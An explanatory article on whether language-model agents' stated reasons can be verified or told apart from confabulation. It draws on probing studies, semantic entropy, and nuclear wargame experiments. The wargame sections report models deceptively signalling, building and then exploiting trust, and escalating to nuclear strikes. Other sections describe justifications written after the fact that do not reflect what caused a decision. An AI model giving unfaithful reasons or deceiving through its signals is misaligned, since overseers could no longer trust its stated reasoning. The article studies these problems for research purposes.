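# Can the stated reasons behind a language model agent's decisions be verified, or told apart from hallucination?

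## What it means to check an agent's stated reason

A language model agent is a program in which a large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, plays a role and chooses among possible actions. Researchers put these agents into simulations as generals, consumers, card players or citizens, often for many turns. The agent usually gives a stated reason for each choice, which is a passage of text explaining why it acted that way. These reasons are a large part of the method's appeal, because actions alone are a poor guide to motives. *What People Almost Did* (Kim and Boggust, 2026) describes two teenagers who post nothing on social media. One drafts a message, worries about who will see it and drops the idea, while the other never thinks of posting. A record of their actions would be the same for both, but a simulation with trustworthy reasons would show the difference.

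Language models can write a plausible reason for almost any choice. Whether anyone can verify such a reason, or tell it from one made up to fit the choice, depends first on how the model produces the reason and the action.

### From prompt to action

A language model takes in text, assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next, draws one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. An agent can therefore learn about its simulated world only through a prompt, which the simulation program assembles at each turn. The prompt template in *APS* (2026), a method for simulating large populations, gives the model the role of an ordinary online user, followed by the agent's profile, its previous attitude, a summary of its neighbours' attitudes, the current event and a numbered list of options. Longer simulations add a memory. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the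 Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues, 2026) describes a common design in which the program stores the agent's observations as text, retrieves the entries that seem relevant, recent or important, and inserts them into a later prompt.

The model then writes a reply containing an action in a form that a program can read. The reply may start with a reasoning trace, the step-by-step text that many models produce before they answer. In the fire evacuation of *LLM-Driven Personalities for Decision Making in Emergency Simulations* (2026), the model returns one of three states (continue, evacuation or panic) and a rationale. The simulator carries out the action, if it can, and updates the world. In the simulated town of *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), the software blocks agents from voting anywhere but the town hall, whatever they have argued.

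The outcome goes into the next prompt. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, write a whole run as one long string:

C₁ ⊕ G₁ ⊕ R₁ ⊕ G₂ ⊕ R₂ ⊕ … 

Here C₁ is the first prompt, G₁ the text the model generates at the first step, R₁ the environment's response, and ⊕ means "followed by". Each part of the string can influence everything after it. The state of the world is stored in a database outside the string, so a researcher can check a sentence about the world against the database.

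Because the model generates text from left to right, a reason can influence only the words that follow it. The *APS* template puts the decision before a brief reason, so the reason is an after-the-fact explanation, although a reasoning trace ahead of both could still have shaped the decision. The evacuation simulation includes its rationale for a different purpose, to orient the model while it generates.

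A reason written before a choice does not necessarily influence it, though. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) gave five small models yes-or-no questions and recorded their internal activity at the last token before the written reasoning. A simple classifier, called a probe, predicted the final answer from that activity with a score above 0.9 on most tasks, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Scores were lower, between 0.69 and 0.88, on logical deduction, where written reasoning helped accuracy most. Pushing the activity along the direction the probe had found often flipped the answer, and did so more often than random pushes of equal size. So on easy questions, the answer was often set before these models wrote any justification. The same push flipped few answers in a model trained to reason at length.

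Probe results also need careful interpretation because, according to *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), a probe may find the eventual answer in a model's activity well before the model would give that answer. In the calculations studied there, the model's preferred answer kept changing during the trace and usually became stably correct only near the end. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) reports that the model tries out candidate answers up to a point within the trace, and that the steps after this point seem to have no causal influence on the result.

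### Why one situation yields different choices

If a model gives "refuse" a probability of 0.7 and "sell" a probability of 0.3, about three runs in ten will end in a sale even though the situation is the same each time. A setting called temperature controls how the model's output is picked. Higher values spread the choice more evenly across the options, and at zero the program always picks the most likely one.

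At temperature zero, a language model should produce the same text every time, but on ordinary servers it does not. In September 2025, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, reported that 1,000 runs of a single prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman at temperature zero produced 80 different texts. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The texts differed because the server processes requests in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes the rounding. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one is chosen. After the engineers made the arithmetic independent of batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

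Such differences grow in an agent because every token becomes input to later steps. Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 runs of agents that repair software. Runs on the same task often diverged within the first few per cent of their tokens and then followed different strategies. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt, but only 15.5% of them in all five attempts.

A single rerun with a different outcome therefore proves little about a stated reason. To learn whether a fact affected a choice, a researcher has to compare how often the agent makes that choice with and without the fact, over many runs. Many runs of one model are also not equivalent to responses from many people. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) found highly consistent ratings even at temperature 1.0, and treats the variation between runs as noise around one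 fixed judgment.

### Rules that anyone can read

Social simulation is much older than language models. In a classical agent-based model, the researcher writes the rule by which each agent decides. The best-known example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues, 2026) runs it on a 20 by 20 grid with agents of two colours. An agent moves to a random empty cell if fewer than 70% of its neighbours share its colour. With eight neighbours, it moves if five share its colour (62.5%) and stays if six do (75%). A researcher can explain each move from this rule, which is a few lines of code, without asking the agent for its reason.

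Blando and colleagues then used a language model for part of one agent's rule, sorting neighbours into similar and different. The larger models they tried did this without changing the simulation's behaviour, while smaller ones failed at simple classifications or called the wrong function. The model took over only a very small part of the decision, and the threshold of 0.7 stayed in the code. Most language model agents have no such threshold to inspect. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) compares both designs in one game about sustainability. Its rule-based agents have explicit numerical preferences for production and attack, so differences between their runs come from differences in those numbers. The language model agents decide through prompts and natural-language reasoning. Taillandier and colleagues write that much of the specification of behaviour is now implicit in the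 model's parameters.

A readable rule shows why a simulated agent moved, but not whether real households move for the same reason, because quite different rules can produce the same overall pattern.

### Five questions about one refusal

Take an invented case. An agent keeps a shop in a simulated village, and its role description tells it to save the last ten sacks of flour for regular customers. A stranger offers the usual price for three sacks. The agent writes "stock is low" and refuses. Someone who asks whether this reason is real may be asking any of the following:

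- Are the facts in the reason true of the simulated world?
- Does the decision follow from them?
- Does the action match the stated decision?
- Did the reason help to produce the action?
- Does it resemble the reasons of the people whom the agent simulates?

The facts in a stated reason are the easiest part to check. If the simulator's inventory shows four sacks, the reason is grounded, meaning its factual claims are true of the simulated world at that moment. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) describes a working check of this kind. A language model extracts claims about prices and stock from trading agents' emails to one another, and an ordinary program compares each claim with the simulator's logs and marks it true, false or undecidable for lack of data. For stock, the check covers only specific current quantities, so it would not cover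 "stock is low", which is clear enough to be true or false only because of the ten sacks in the role description.

The refusal follows logically, because four sacks are fewer than ten and the buyer is a stranger. But the agent's three words leave out the rule about regular customers, so the checker has to supply it from the prompt. A generous checker can nearly always find a missing premise that rescues a bad argument. A reason is sound if it is grounded and the decision follows from it. Cox and colleagues sort reasoning traces in the same way, by whether the premises are true and whether the conclusion follows. When they forced a model towards a wrong answer, it sometimes invented a premise to fit. In one trace, it called the footballer Lionel Messi a basketball player.

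The log is enough to check whether an agent's action matches its stated decision. The agent may write that it refuses to sell and then enter the code for a sale. The simulator can also cause a mismatch, as when Emergence World blocks a vote that an agent has decided to cast.

A reason is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the decision. This is much harder to check, because the cause isn't recorded in the text or the database. To test the shopkeeper's reason, a researcher could run the scene 100 times with four sacks in the inventory and 100 times with forty, telling the agent the true count each time. If refusals drop from 90 with four sacks to 5 with forty, low stock was influencing the decision. If they stay at 90, something else was causing them, perhaps the stranger's name, an old quarrel in the agent's memory, or the position of "refuse" in the list of options. Even a clear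 result only shows a tendency in that situation, and any single refusal may still have had another cause.

This experiment changes the stock level but not the sentence about it. The number in the prompt might cause the refusal directly while the words "stock is low" have no effect, and the stated reason would still be correct. An explanation can therefore be faithful even if it came too late to influence the decision. To find out whether the written reason affected the decision, a researcher has to alter the writing.

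Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, criticize interventions because even removing a comma can change a model's output, so a changed action may reflect the wording of the edit rather than its meaning. Asking for an explanation can also affect the decision. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls measuring faithfulness an open validation problem, since every test is a proxy with its own assumptions and results vary across tasks and models. For the shopkeeper, these objections are a reason to vary the wording as well as the stock, and to trust an effect that holds under both changes.

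Showing that a simulated agent resembles people requires evidence from outside the simulation. Real shopkeepers might keep their last sacks for regulars, or they might raise the price. Kim and Boggust call a simulation representationally adequate if its reasoning traces match what members of the simulated population would say in that situation. They distinguish this from faithfulness. If a trace is unfaithful, a good match shows only that the agent's rationalisation sounds like the reasons people give. What people say is also an imperfect guide to why they act, because they have only partial access to their own reasons.

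Small changes to the story show that the five questions can have different answers. Suppose interviews have shown that real shopkeepers save their last sacks for regulars, and that the agent gives the same reason, "stock is low", in every version.

| What happens | Facts true | Decision follows | Action matches | Reason at work | Resembles people's reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four sacks remain. The agent refuses the stranger, and would refuse with forty. | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
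| Forty sacks remain, but an outdated memory entry gives four. The agent refuses, and sells once someone corrects the entry. | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Four sacks remain and the buyer is a regular. The agent refuses, and would sell with forty. | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Four sacks remain. The agent writes that it refuses the stranger, but its action code is a sale. | yes | yes | no | no | yes |

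The agent that would turn the stranger away even with a full storeroom gives a reason that is sound but not faithful. An auditor who checked that reason against the inventory and the role description would find nothing wrong with it. The agent with the outdated memory gives a faithful but ungrounded reason, from which its designer can learn that the memory needs repair.

All four versions might be plausible, meaning that they convince a reader, but that would not settle any of the five questions. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which people often found a model's explanation persuasive even though its answer was wrong. Taillandier and colleagues use the term "Fluency Fallacy" for the failure to tell valid decisions from invalid ones when the justifications are fluent. They propose a way to measure it but have no data yet. Readers would score the plausibility of many decisions whose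 validity the simulator can establish, and the researcher would compute how well the scores separate valid decisions from invalid ones. A result of 0.5 would mean that the readers did no better than chance.

### Hallucination and confabulation

Hallucination here means fluent output that is false or that the material given to the model does not support. The literature has no agreed definition. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited 91 papers with the word in their titles and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 thought hallucination should be kept apart from openly expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own paper had done so. The definition matters for the shopkeeper with the outdated memory, whose claim about the stock is false but supported by the prompt. The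 claim is a hallucination if the test is truth, but not if the test is support from the given material. Many hallucination papers also call a text "faithful" when it agrees with its source, which is a separate matter from whether a stated reason reflects the cause of a decision.

A confabulated reason is a stated reason that does not reflect what produced the decision. The term does not imply an intent to deceive. It comes from medicine, where it describes patients, often with brain damage, who give false accounts of their past and believe them. Research on language models uses the term in several ways. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) defines a confabulation as a wrong answer that is also arbitrary and varies with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model given identical instructions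 sometimes names the correct target of the cancer drug sotorasib and sometimes a wrong one. Kim and colleagues use the term for nearly the reverse, an error that persists under every rephrasing and setting they try. If any of these produces the right answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion". In *ReFACT* (2025), a test set of scientific errors, confabulation means fluent and plausible content with subtle factual mistakes. Cox and colleagues use the term only for false premises from which the model's answer does follow.

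All these uses require a falsehood somewhere, but a confabulated reason need not contain one. The shopkeeper who would refuse strangers at any level of stock is telling the truth about the four sacks. That reason will pass a fact check, and it will also pass a check for inconsistent answers if the agent repeats it on every run. It need not be a lie either. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that a model generates its explanations by the same process as its answers, without access to information about that process. On that view, the shopkeeper has no record of the real cause to conceal.

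## Nuclear crisis wargames, where the reasons are read but not tested

In a wargame, players act for governments or commanders in an invented conflict. Language models that play wargames usually write down their reasons, and researchers have collected many of the reasons models gave for using nuclear weapons.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment of this kind. Eight nation agents, all running on the same model, interacted for 14 simulated days. Each day an agent wrote up to 250 words of private reasoning and then chose from 27 actions, which ranged from trade talks to a full nuclear attack. The researchers asked for the reasoning first to make the choices more strategic and to have text to study. In the scenario that started without a conflict, nuclear actions made up about 0.2%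 of GPT-3.5's choices, none of GPT-4's, and about 7% of those made by GPT-4-Base, a version not trained for safety or to follow instructions.

GPT-3.5, playing a nation called Red, justified a full nuclear attack on Purple as a way to "neutralize their nuclear threat" and establish Red's dominance. GPT-4-Base once wrote, "We have it! Let's use it." The simulator records which nations have nuclear weapons, so anyone can check whether Purple had them, but this doesn't show whether those weapons caused Red's attack. Rivera and colleagues proposed pausing games just before an escalation and rerunning that moment many times to see whether the model escalates consistently, but they left this to future research. Reruns alone would show how often a model attacks but wouldn't explain why it does.

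### A game built to record reasoning

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) designed a much more elaborate nuclear crisis game. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, six for each pair of models and one for each model against itself. The games lasted 329 turns and produced about 780,000 words of reasoning.

Two invented nuclear powers compete for territory. On every turn, each model goes through the same sequence:

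1. In the reflection phase, it assesses the situation, the opponent's credibility and its own ability to forecast.
2. It forecasts the opponent's next action and gives its confidence and its reasons.
3. It declares an intention, the signal, which need not be honest.
4. It chooses an action and adds a private rationale, along with a statement relating the action to its forecast.

The program passes the reflection and the forecast word for word to the later phases. Both sides move at the same time and receive each other's signals only on the next turn. The 30 possible actions run from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Payne scores them from −95 to 1,000, with a first tactical nuclear strike at 450 and a threat to destroy cities at 850, but the models receive only verbal descriptions.

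The side with the higher action gains territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points wins the game. Payne also added accidents. When a model chooses an action at the nuclear level, the program has a 5 to 15% chance of replacing it with one up to three steps higher. Only the side whose action was replaced learns that it was an accident.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight listed concessions, even when it was losing.

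### What the logs can check

Because the models commit themselves to forecasts and signals, Payne can compare much of their text with what happened next.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average forecast error, in points | 85 | 97 | 149 |
| Forecasts within 50 points of the opponent's action | 66% | 59% | 51% |
| Signals within 50 points of the model's own action | 72% | 75% | 50% |
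| Games won against other models | 8 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 4 of 12 |

The 50-point margin is easier to meet at the bottom of the scale than near the top. Large military exercises score 40 and a full-scale conventional assault scores 80, so a model that announces exercises and then invades counts as matching its signal. Between 250 and 950, neighbouring actions are at least 100 points apart, so a difference of one step counts as a mismatch. Payne reports that Claude's signals matched its actions 84% of the time at low levels, but only 27% at middle levels and 40% at high ones, and interprets this as a strategy of building trust and then exploiting it. If those figures use the same margin, the uneven spacing of the scale explains some of the difference.

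Claims about the effects of an action can also be checked. Models often justified nuclear threats by the hope that the opponent would back down. Across 268 actions at the nuclear level, opponents de-escalated on the next turn only 25% of the time. The expectation of a retreat was therefore usually wrong, although it could still have been the real reason for the choice.

Without a log of the action a model chose, a reader can easily misjudge its stated reason. In one turn of a game about the survival of a regime, GPT-5.2 signalled a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes (725), chose that action, and described it as "strictly limited to military targets". An accident then turned the campaign into strategic nuclear war (1,000), which includes attacks on population centres. The signal looks deceptive and the rationale absurd when compared with the action that the program carried out, but both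 fit the action that GPT-5.2 chose. Payne's paper is inconsistent about this. Some footnotes and one appendix treat all-out war as GPT-5.2's choice, while the main results attribute both of its all-out wars to accidents. Gemini made the only deliberate choice of strategic nuclear war.

The models also rated their own forecasting, judgement of credibility and self-awareness. In the introduction, Payne presents these ratings as a way to see whether they correlate with performance, but the results only quote from the self-assessments. In one, GPT-5.2 wrote that it had not turned its handling of uncertainty into better predictions. Payne could compare each rating with the size of the next forecasting error. A strong correlation would show that a model can judge its own skill, but not that it knows why it chose a particular action.

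### Do the rationales inform the decisions?

Payne writes that the sequence of phases allows an analysis of whether rationales "inform decisions, or merely accompany them". An appendix briefly discusses patterns that suggest a connection between rationales and decisions, and one that suggests the opposite. It reports no experiment that changed a reflection or a forecast and ran the turn again.

There is still a good case for treating the text as evidence of strategic reasoning. The models wrote it before they acted, and the program gave it back to them when they chose their actions. All three models received the same scenarios and national profiles, but their texts and behaviour differed in corresponding ways. Gemini described unpredictability as a strategy in 29% of its turns, Claude in 14% and GPT-5.2 in none, and Gemini's actions departed from its signals most often. Claude wrote that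 threatening cities would show resolve "without actually using strategic weapons", and in 14 games it never went beyond that threat. GPT-5.2 wrote about sparing population centres, and its most extreme choices, 725 and 950, stopped short of all-out war.

The models' descriptions of one another were also specific enough to check, and they were often accurate. Claude called GPT-5.2 a habitual bluffer that kept retreating from its own threats, which matched how GPT-5.2 played in games without a deadline. If the stated reasoning had no bearing on the models' choices, it is not obvious why it would describe opponents this accurately.

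The best evidence concerns deadlines. In a contest over mining rights that ended on turn 15, GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It wrote that there was "no future turn to recover", made a limited nuclear strike and won. GPT-5.2 was more restrained in games without a deadline, as we would expect if the deadline drove that choice. It used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six open-ended games and in all eight of its games with deadlines. This comparison is close to the test of changing the invented shopkeeper's stock.

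However, Payne acknowledges that deadlines came with particular scenarios, so their effect cannot be fully isolated. In one deadline scenario, the model was told that failing to strike first meant "certain destruction", and in another that "all options must be considered". The open-ended games included neither statement. The comparison shows that GPT-5.2 responded to its situation, but not how much of the response was due to the deadline it cited.

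The other arguments are weaker. Payne points out that a model cannot look ahead to its decision while it writes its reflection. But Cox and colleagues could often predict a small model's answer from its internal activity before it had written any reasoning, so a reflection written before a decision may not have caused it. Claude's stated limit and its actual limit might both come from a disposition acquired in training, without the explanation affecting what Claude did. The link between good forecasts and winning is based on three models, and Claude, the best forecaster, won all six of its open-ended games against other models but only two of six with deadlines.

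The prompt also creates some of the agreement between reasoning and action. It requires a model that acts below the level it forecast for its opponent to explain why this is the best strategy, and a model that acts at or above that level to explain why it accepts the risk. The model writes this explanation in the same reply as its choice, so a justification appears whichever action it takes. Payne calls the models' assessments of their opponents unprompted, but the reflection phase asks for such assessments.

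Payne's evidence against a connection between reasoning and behaviour comes from GPT-5.2. In open-ended games, it recognised that its position was getting worse and that opponents were exploiting its restraint, but it carried on as before. Payne suspects that training on human ratings gave it a preference for avoiding escalation, but he has no access to the training data that could confirm this. The appendix argues that reasoning and behaviour matched under deadlines, because GPT-5.2 went to strategic nuclear war once it saw the alternative as "certain strategic defeat". However, that phrase comes from the mining contest, in which GPT-5.2 chose a single limited strike. The two all-out wars happened by accident in other games.

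A smaller experiment has enough repetitions to show a statistical link between the words in a model's reasoning and its actions. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) used a crisis with nine rounds written in advance and asked models only for the last move. In one version, the model's side is already winning and the opponent cannot retaliate, so a nuclear launch is unnecessary. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 12 of 30 runs in English. It launched in 1 of the 13 runs whose reasoning contained moral vocabulary, such as "genocide" or "civilians", and in 11 of the 17 runs without such words.

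Touchent takes this as a sign that moral language is part of a way of reasoning and is not added afterwards, but says the data cannot establish causality. A tendency towards restraint could produce both the moral words and the decision not to launch. The list of moral words also came from reading these same traces, so the link needs testing on new ones.

Touchent then varied the language in which the model was told to reason. Adding an instruction to write all analysis in English raised the launch rate from 40% to 93%. With the same English prompt and an instruction to write the analysis in Japanese, the rate was 37%. The instruction about how to reason therefore affected the model's decision. But changing the language changes every sentence of the reasoning at once, so the experiment cannot show whether the moral argument, or any other single reason, caused the decision.

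### Does the game cause the escalation?

Many of the reasons in Payne's transcripts closely follow the prompt. In one scenario, the instructions for a declining power include the line "appearing weak will accelerate your decline", and Claude, playing that power, wrote that it could not risk appearing weak. Another scenario includes a warning that allies will defect if the model backs down. The scoring rule rewards the side that takes the more escalatory action. A model that escalates under these conditions may be following its instructions, and a reason that repeats those instructions might correctly explain its choice.

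Dustin League and William Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, suggest in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (War on the Rocks, 2026) that the game's objectives explain much of the escalation. They describe three versions of a border crisis between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue. In the first, the players set their own goals and avoided war, although there were nuclear demonstrations. In the second, Red received new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third, Red was explicitly told to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

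League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say their results cannot separate the game's effect from the model's disposition. Their players could also describe any move in their own words, while Payne's had to choose from a menu. A menu with many nuclear options might encourage players to choose them, and nobody knows which difference between the studies mattered.

Payne's tournament cannot settle the matter either, because all of its games had a menu, high stakes and a scoring rule that favours escalation, and none removed these while keeping the rest of the scenario fixed. It does show that the game alone doesn't explain the results. In the same alliance scenario, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling (125), while the game between Claude and Gemini reached a threat against cities within 16 turns. Perhaps the objective determines how much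 pressure there is to escalate, and the model's disposition determines how it responds.

League and Dawson propose an experiment that could separate these influences. It would use one fixed version of one model and a single scenario, and vary whether the game or the player sets the goal and whether the player chooses from a menu or writes freely. They estimate it would take a few hundred runs.

The results would also help test the stated reasons. If Red stops using nuclear weapons whenever the explicit objective is missing, a rationale that mentions only Blue's weakness leaves out something the strike depended on. If the strikes continue without the objective, a rationale that appeals to it becomes doubtful. League and Dawson saw an extreme case of insensitivity to circumstances in a set of Napoleonic wargames, where France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of what had happened earlier in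 the game. If the French player had explained that invasion by the current position of the armies, the reason would have been confabulated, even if it fitted the map.

### Comparisons with human players

Researchers could also judge a model's reasons by whether human players in the same position would act and argue similarly. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 48 teams of national security experts, 214 people in all, with teams simulated by three OpenAI models in a wargame about a crisis in the Taiwan Strait. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The more capable GPT-4 and GPT-4o did so for only 10 and 9 actions, respectively.

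The models also wrote discussions among the imagined team members before choosing, and these resembled human debate much less. Lamparth and colleagues describe a "farcical harmony" with little real exchange between the players. How aggressive the team's actions were also depended on whether the model wrote a discussion or gave the actions directly. The players' assigned characters made no significant difference, even when they were as extreme as "pacifist" or "aggressive sociopath". This casts doubt on any reason that appeals to such a character, such as explaining a team's restraint by a simulated player's pacifism.

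Newer models also show a gap between tone and action. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, gave six models the same briefings and lists of actions that students received in four crisis exercises. Stability and de-escalation was the most common main theme in every model's explanations, at roughly 34 to 38%. Yet in the two-round exercises, all six models chose significantly more severe actions in the second round.

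This does not prove that the explanations were false. Solopova and colleagues had another model, GPT-4o, sort the explanations by theme, and their definition of the de-escalation theme includes deterrence and signals to adversaries, so an honest explanation of a naval deployment meant to deter an attack could fall under it. The students' choices also became more severe. The format of the exercise is a bigger obstacle to treating the explanations as causes, because the prompt asks for the title of each action first and the explanation second, so every explanation comes after the choice it justifies.

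### Measuring how well readers judge the reasons

Without an experiment, readers can judge a rationale only by their impression of it. Payne finds in Claude a strategic sophistication "comparable to graduate-level analysis", and the "fluency fallacy" casts doubt on judgements like this. Taillandier and colleagues expect the fallacy to be worst in complex situations with little factual feedback, over long conversations, and where no strict physical or accounting rules limit what agents can do. They also suspect, though they have no data yet, that subject experts without a background in simulation are especially prone to it. A strategist reading transcripts of a simulated nuclear crisis would be likely to make this mistake, since there has been no nuclear war between nuclear powers to compare them with.

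Their proposed index, which they have not yet measured on any group of readers, turns the plausibility ratings, from 0 to 1, into a single number:

fluency fallacy index = 1 − AUC

AUC, short for "area under the curve", is a standard measure of how well a score separates two groups. Here it is the share of all pairs of one valid and one invalid decision in which the valid decision has the higher rating, with ties counting as half.

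Take six invented decisions. A reader gives the three valid ones ratings of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, and the three invalid ones 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4. That makes nine pairs:

| Rating of the valid decision | Against 0.8 | Against 0.7 | Against 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | higher | higher | higher |
| 0.6 | lower | lower | higher |
| 0.5 | lower | lower | higher |

The valid decision is rated higher in five of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 5/9, or about 0.56, and the index is about 0.44. A reader who always rated valid decisions higher than invalid ones would have an index of 0, and one who guessed would have about 0.5. An index above 0.5 means that the invalid decisions tend to have the more convincing justifications. The reader in the example gave the highest rating to a valid decision but did hardly better than guessing overall.

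The index depends only on the order of the ratings. If the same reader added 0.1 to each rating, the index would stay at 0.44, but the average rating of the invalid decisions would rise from 0.63 to 0.73. Taillandier and colleagues do not rely on that simpler measure because it does not distinguish a lenient reader from a misled one.

They also recommend hiding the agents' text from evaluators, who would judge the behaviour only from logs of actions and resources. This would prevent persuasive writing from biasing a study of escalation, but would leave the reasons unexamined.

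Using the index on a nuclear wargame would be difficult because someone must first decide which decisions are valid. Taillandier and colleagues accept several standards, including the explicit rules of the simulation, a ledger of resources, and whether a decision responds sensibly when a researcher changes the conditions. A decision can meet one standard and fail another, since an action may obey every rule and still have nothing to do with the facts in its justification. Payne's rules determine how much territory a nuclear strike gains, but not whether GPT-5.2's strike on the last turn of the mining contest was a valid decision. A researcher could get a clearer answer by replaying that turn many times with GPT-5.2 ahead instead of behind and counting the strikes. If GPT-5.2 struck at the same rate, being behind did not cause the strikes, however convincing its rationale sounds. Payne has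 published the code and the full results, so other researchers could set up that turn again.

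## Hallucination detectors and ledgers, which check facts and uncertainty

Replaying a turn of a wargame under changed conditions takes many runs and a researcher who can rebuild the scene. Research on hallucination offers simpler tests that don't change the situation. Some measure whether a model keeps giving the same answer, and others compare its claims with a record of the facts. Researchers designed most of these tests for factual questions, which usually have one right answer, but a decision may have several reasons, or none that the agent mentions.

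### Measuring uncertainty by meaning

Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues developed to detect arbitrary wrong answers, measures how much the meaning of a model's answers varies when the question stays the same. It has three steps:

1. The model answers the same prompt several times, with only the random seed changing. Farquhar and colleagues used ten answers at temperature 1.
2. Another language model compares the answers and puts two of them in the same group if each one implies the other. In reply to a question about the capital of France, "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" belong together.
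3. The program estimates the probability p of each group and computes the entropy.

SE = −Σ p ln p

The sum runs over the groups. In the standard version, p is calculated from the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens in its answers. When those probabilities are unavailable, p is the share of answers that fall into the group. The two versions performed about equally well.

Semantic entropy improves on older measures mainly by grouping answers by meaning, whereas the older measures count "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different answers. Across 30 combinations of tasks and models, it separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over exact wordings and 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true. The models tested, such as LLaMA 2, are now old, and the researchers withheld the source passages because the models made too few errors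 when given them.

A stated reason often contains several claims, which need to be separated before their uncertainty is measured. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and extracted 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. They then measured uncertainty as the entropy across those answers and the original claim. They used questions instead of regenerating each sentence because a new sentence might be about the person's family instead of their profession. Similarly, one rationale for a nuclear strike might discuss the deadline and the next the opponent's arsenal, even if the model is certain about both.

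### One refusal, sampled ten times

Suppose a researcher reruns the invented shopkeeper's refusal ten times and collects the reasons. Five say that stock is low, three that regular customers are coming tomorrow, and two that the stranger still owes money for last month's flour. Using shares as probabilities, the entropy is:

SE = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03 nats

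Entropy is measured in nats when it is calculated with the natural logarithm. Ten reasons with the same meaning would have an entropy of 0, and ten with different meanings would have the maximum, ln 10, or about 2.30 nats.

A detector that flags anything above 0.5 would flag this agent, even though all three reasons could be true and contribute to the refusal. By contrast, if a model names three different birthdays for one person, at least two must be wrong.

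The detector gives the opposite result for the shopkeeper who would turn strangers away even with a full storeroom. If this agent writes "stock is low" every time, the entropy is 0 and the detector passes the confabulated reason, because the calculation doesn't include what the agent would do with forty sacks.

The grouping step can also make consistent answers look uncertain. "Four sacks remain, and I keep ten for regulars" implies that stock is low, but not the reverse. A strict judge would therefore put the two statements in separate groups. If the agent's answers were split evenly between them, the entropy would be ln 2, or about 0.69, even though every answer cited the same shortage. Farquhar and colleagues describe a similar false alarm. A model dated the launch of a British broadcaster's digital service sometimes to 1998 and sometimes to 1 October 1998, and the method classified the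 answer as a confabulation.

A high score is a reason not to quote a single transcript. The published run might mention the stranger's debt even though eight of the ten samples gave a different explanation. A low score is much harder to interpret. Farquhar told the University of Oxford (2024), "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

Later methods also focus on uncertainty. Oxford researchers followed up with Semantic Entropy Probes, which The Decoder's *Researchers develop low-cost method to detect AI hallucinations* (2024) describes as a way to detect uncertainty and hallucinations with less computation. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) treats incompatible answers to one question as a sign that the model has no stable belief. Even if that is right, a stable explanation doesn't show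 that the model has correctly identified the cause of its decision.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest an extension that would be more useful here. It varies the input by rephrasing it or posing counterfactual scenarios, such as a change in the shopkeeper's stock.

### Errors that a model repeats with confidence

A model's certainty does not reliably show that its answer is right, even on plain facts. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for wrong answers that a model gives with high certainty although it knows the right one. They selected trivia questions that a model answered correctly in repeated attempts, then asked them again in a slightly different setting, such as a message from a child who needs help with a school project. They counted the new wrong answers that the model gave with certainty above a threshold they had set to separate right from wrong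 answers as well as possible.

Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were above the threshold. The problem appeared with all three measures of certainty, including semantic entropy. Many of the same questions produced confident errors in two different settings, so the problem was not just noise. For one Llama model, with semantic entropy as the measure, the two sets of confident errors overlapped by about 17%, compared with less than 3% for random sets of wrong answers.

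Training a model to follow instructions made it more confident in its wrong answers. About a fifth of wrong answers had a probability of at least 0.5 in a basic Mistral model, and at least 0.9 in the version trained to follow instructions. The models tested were fairly small, with 7 to 27 billion parameters, so the exact rates may not hold for current ones.

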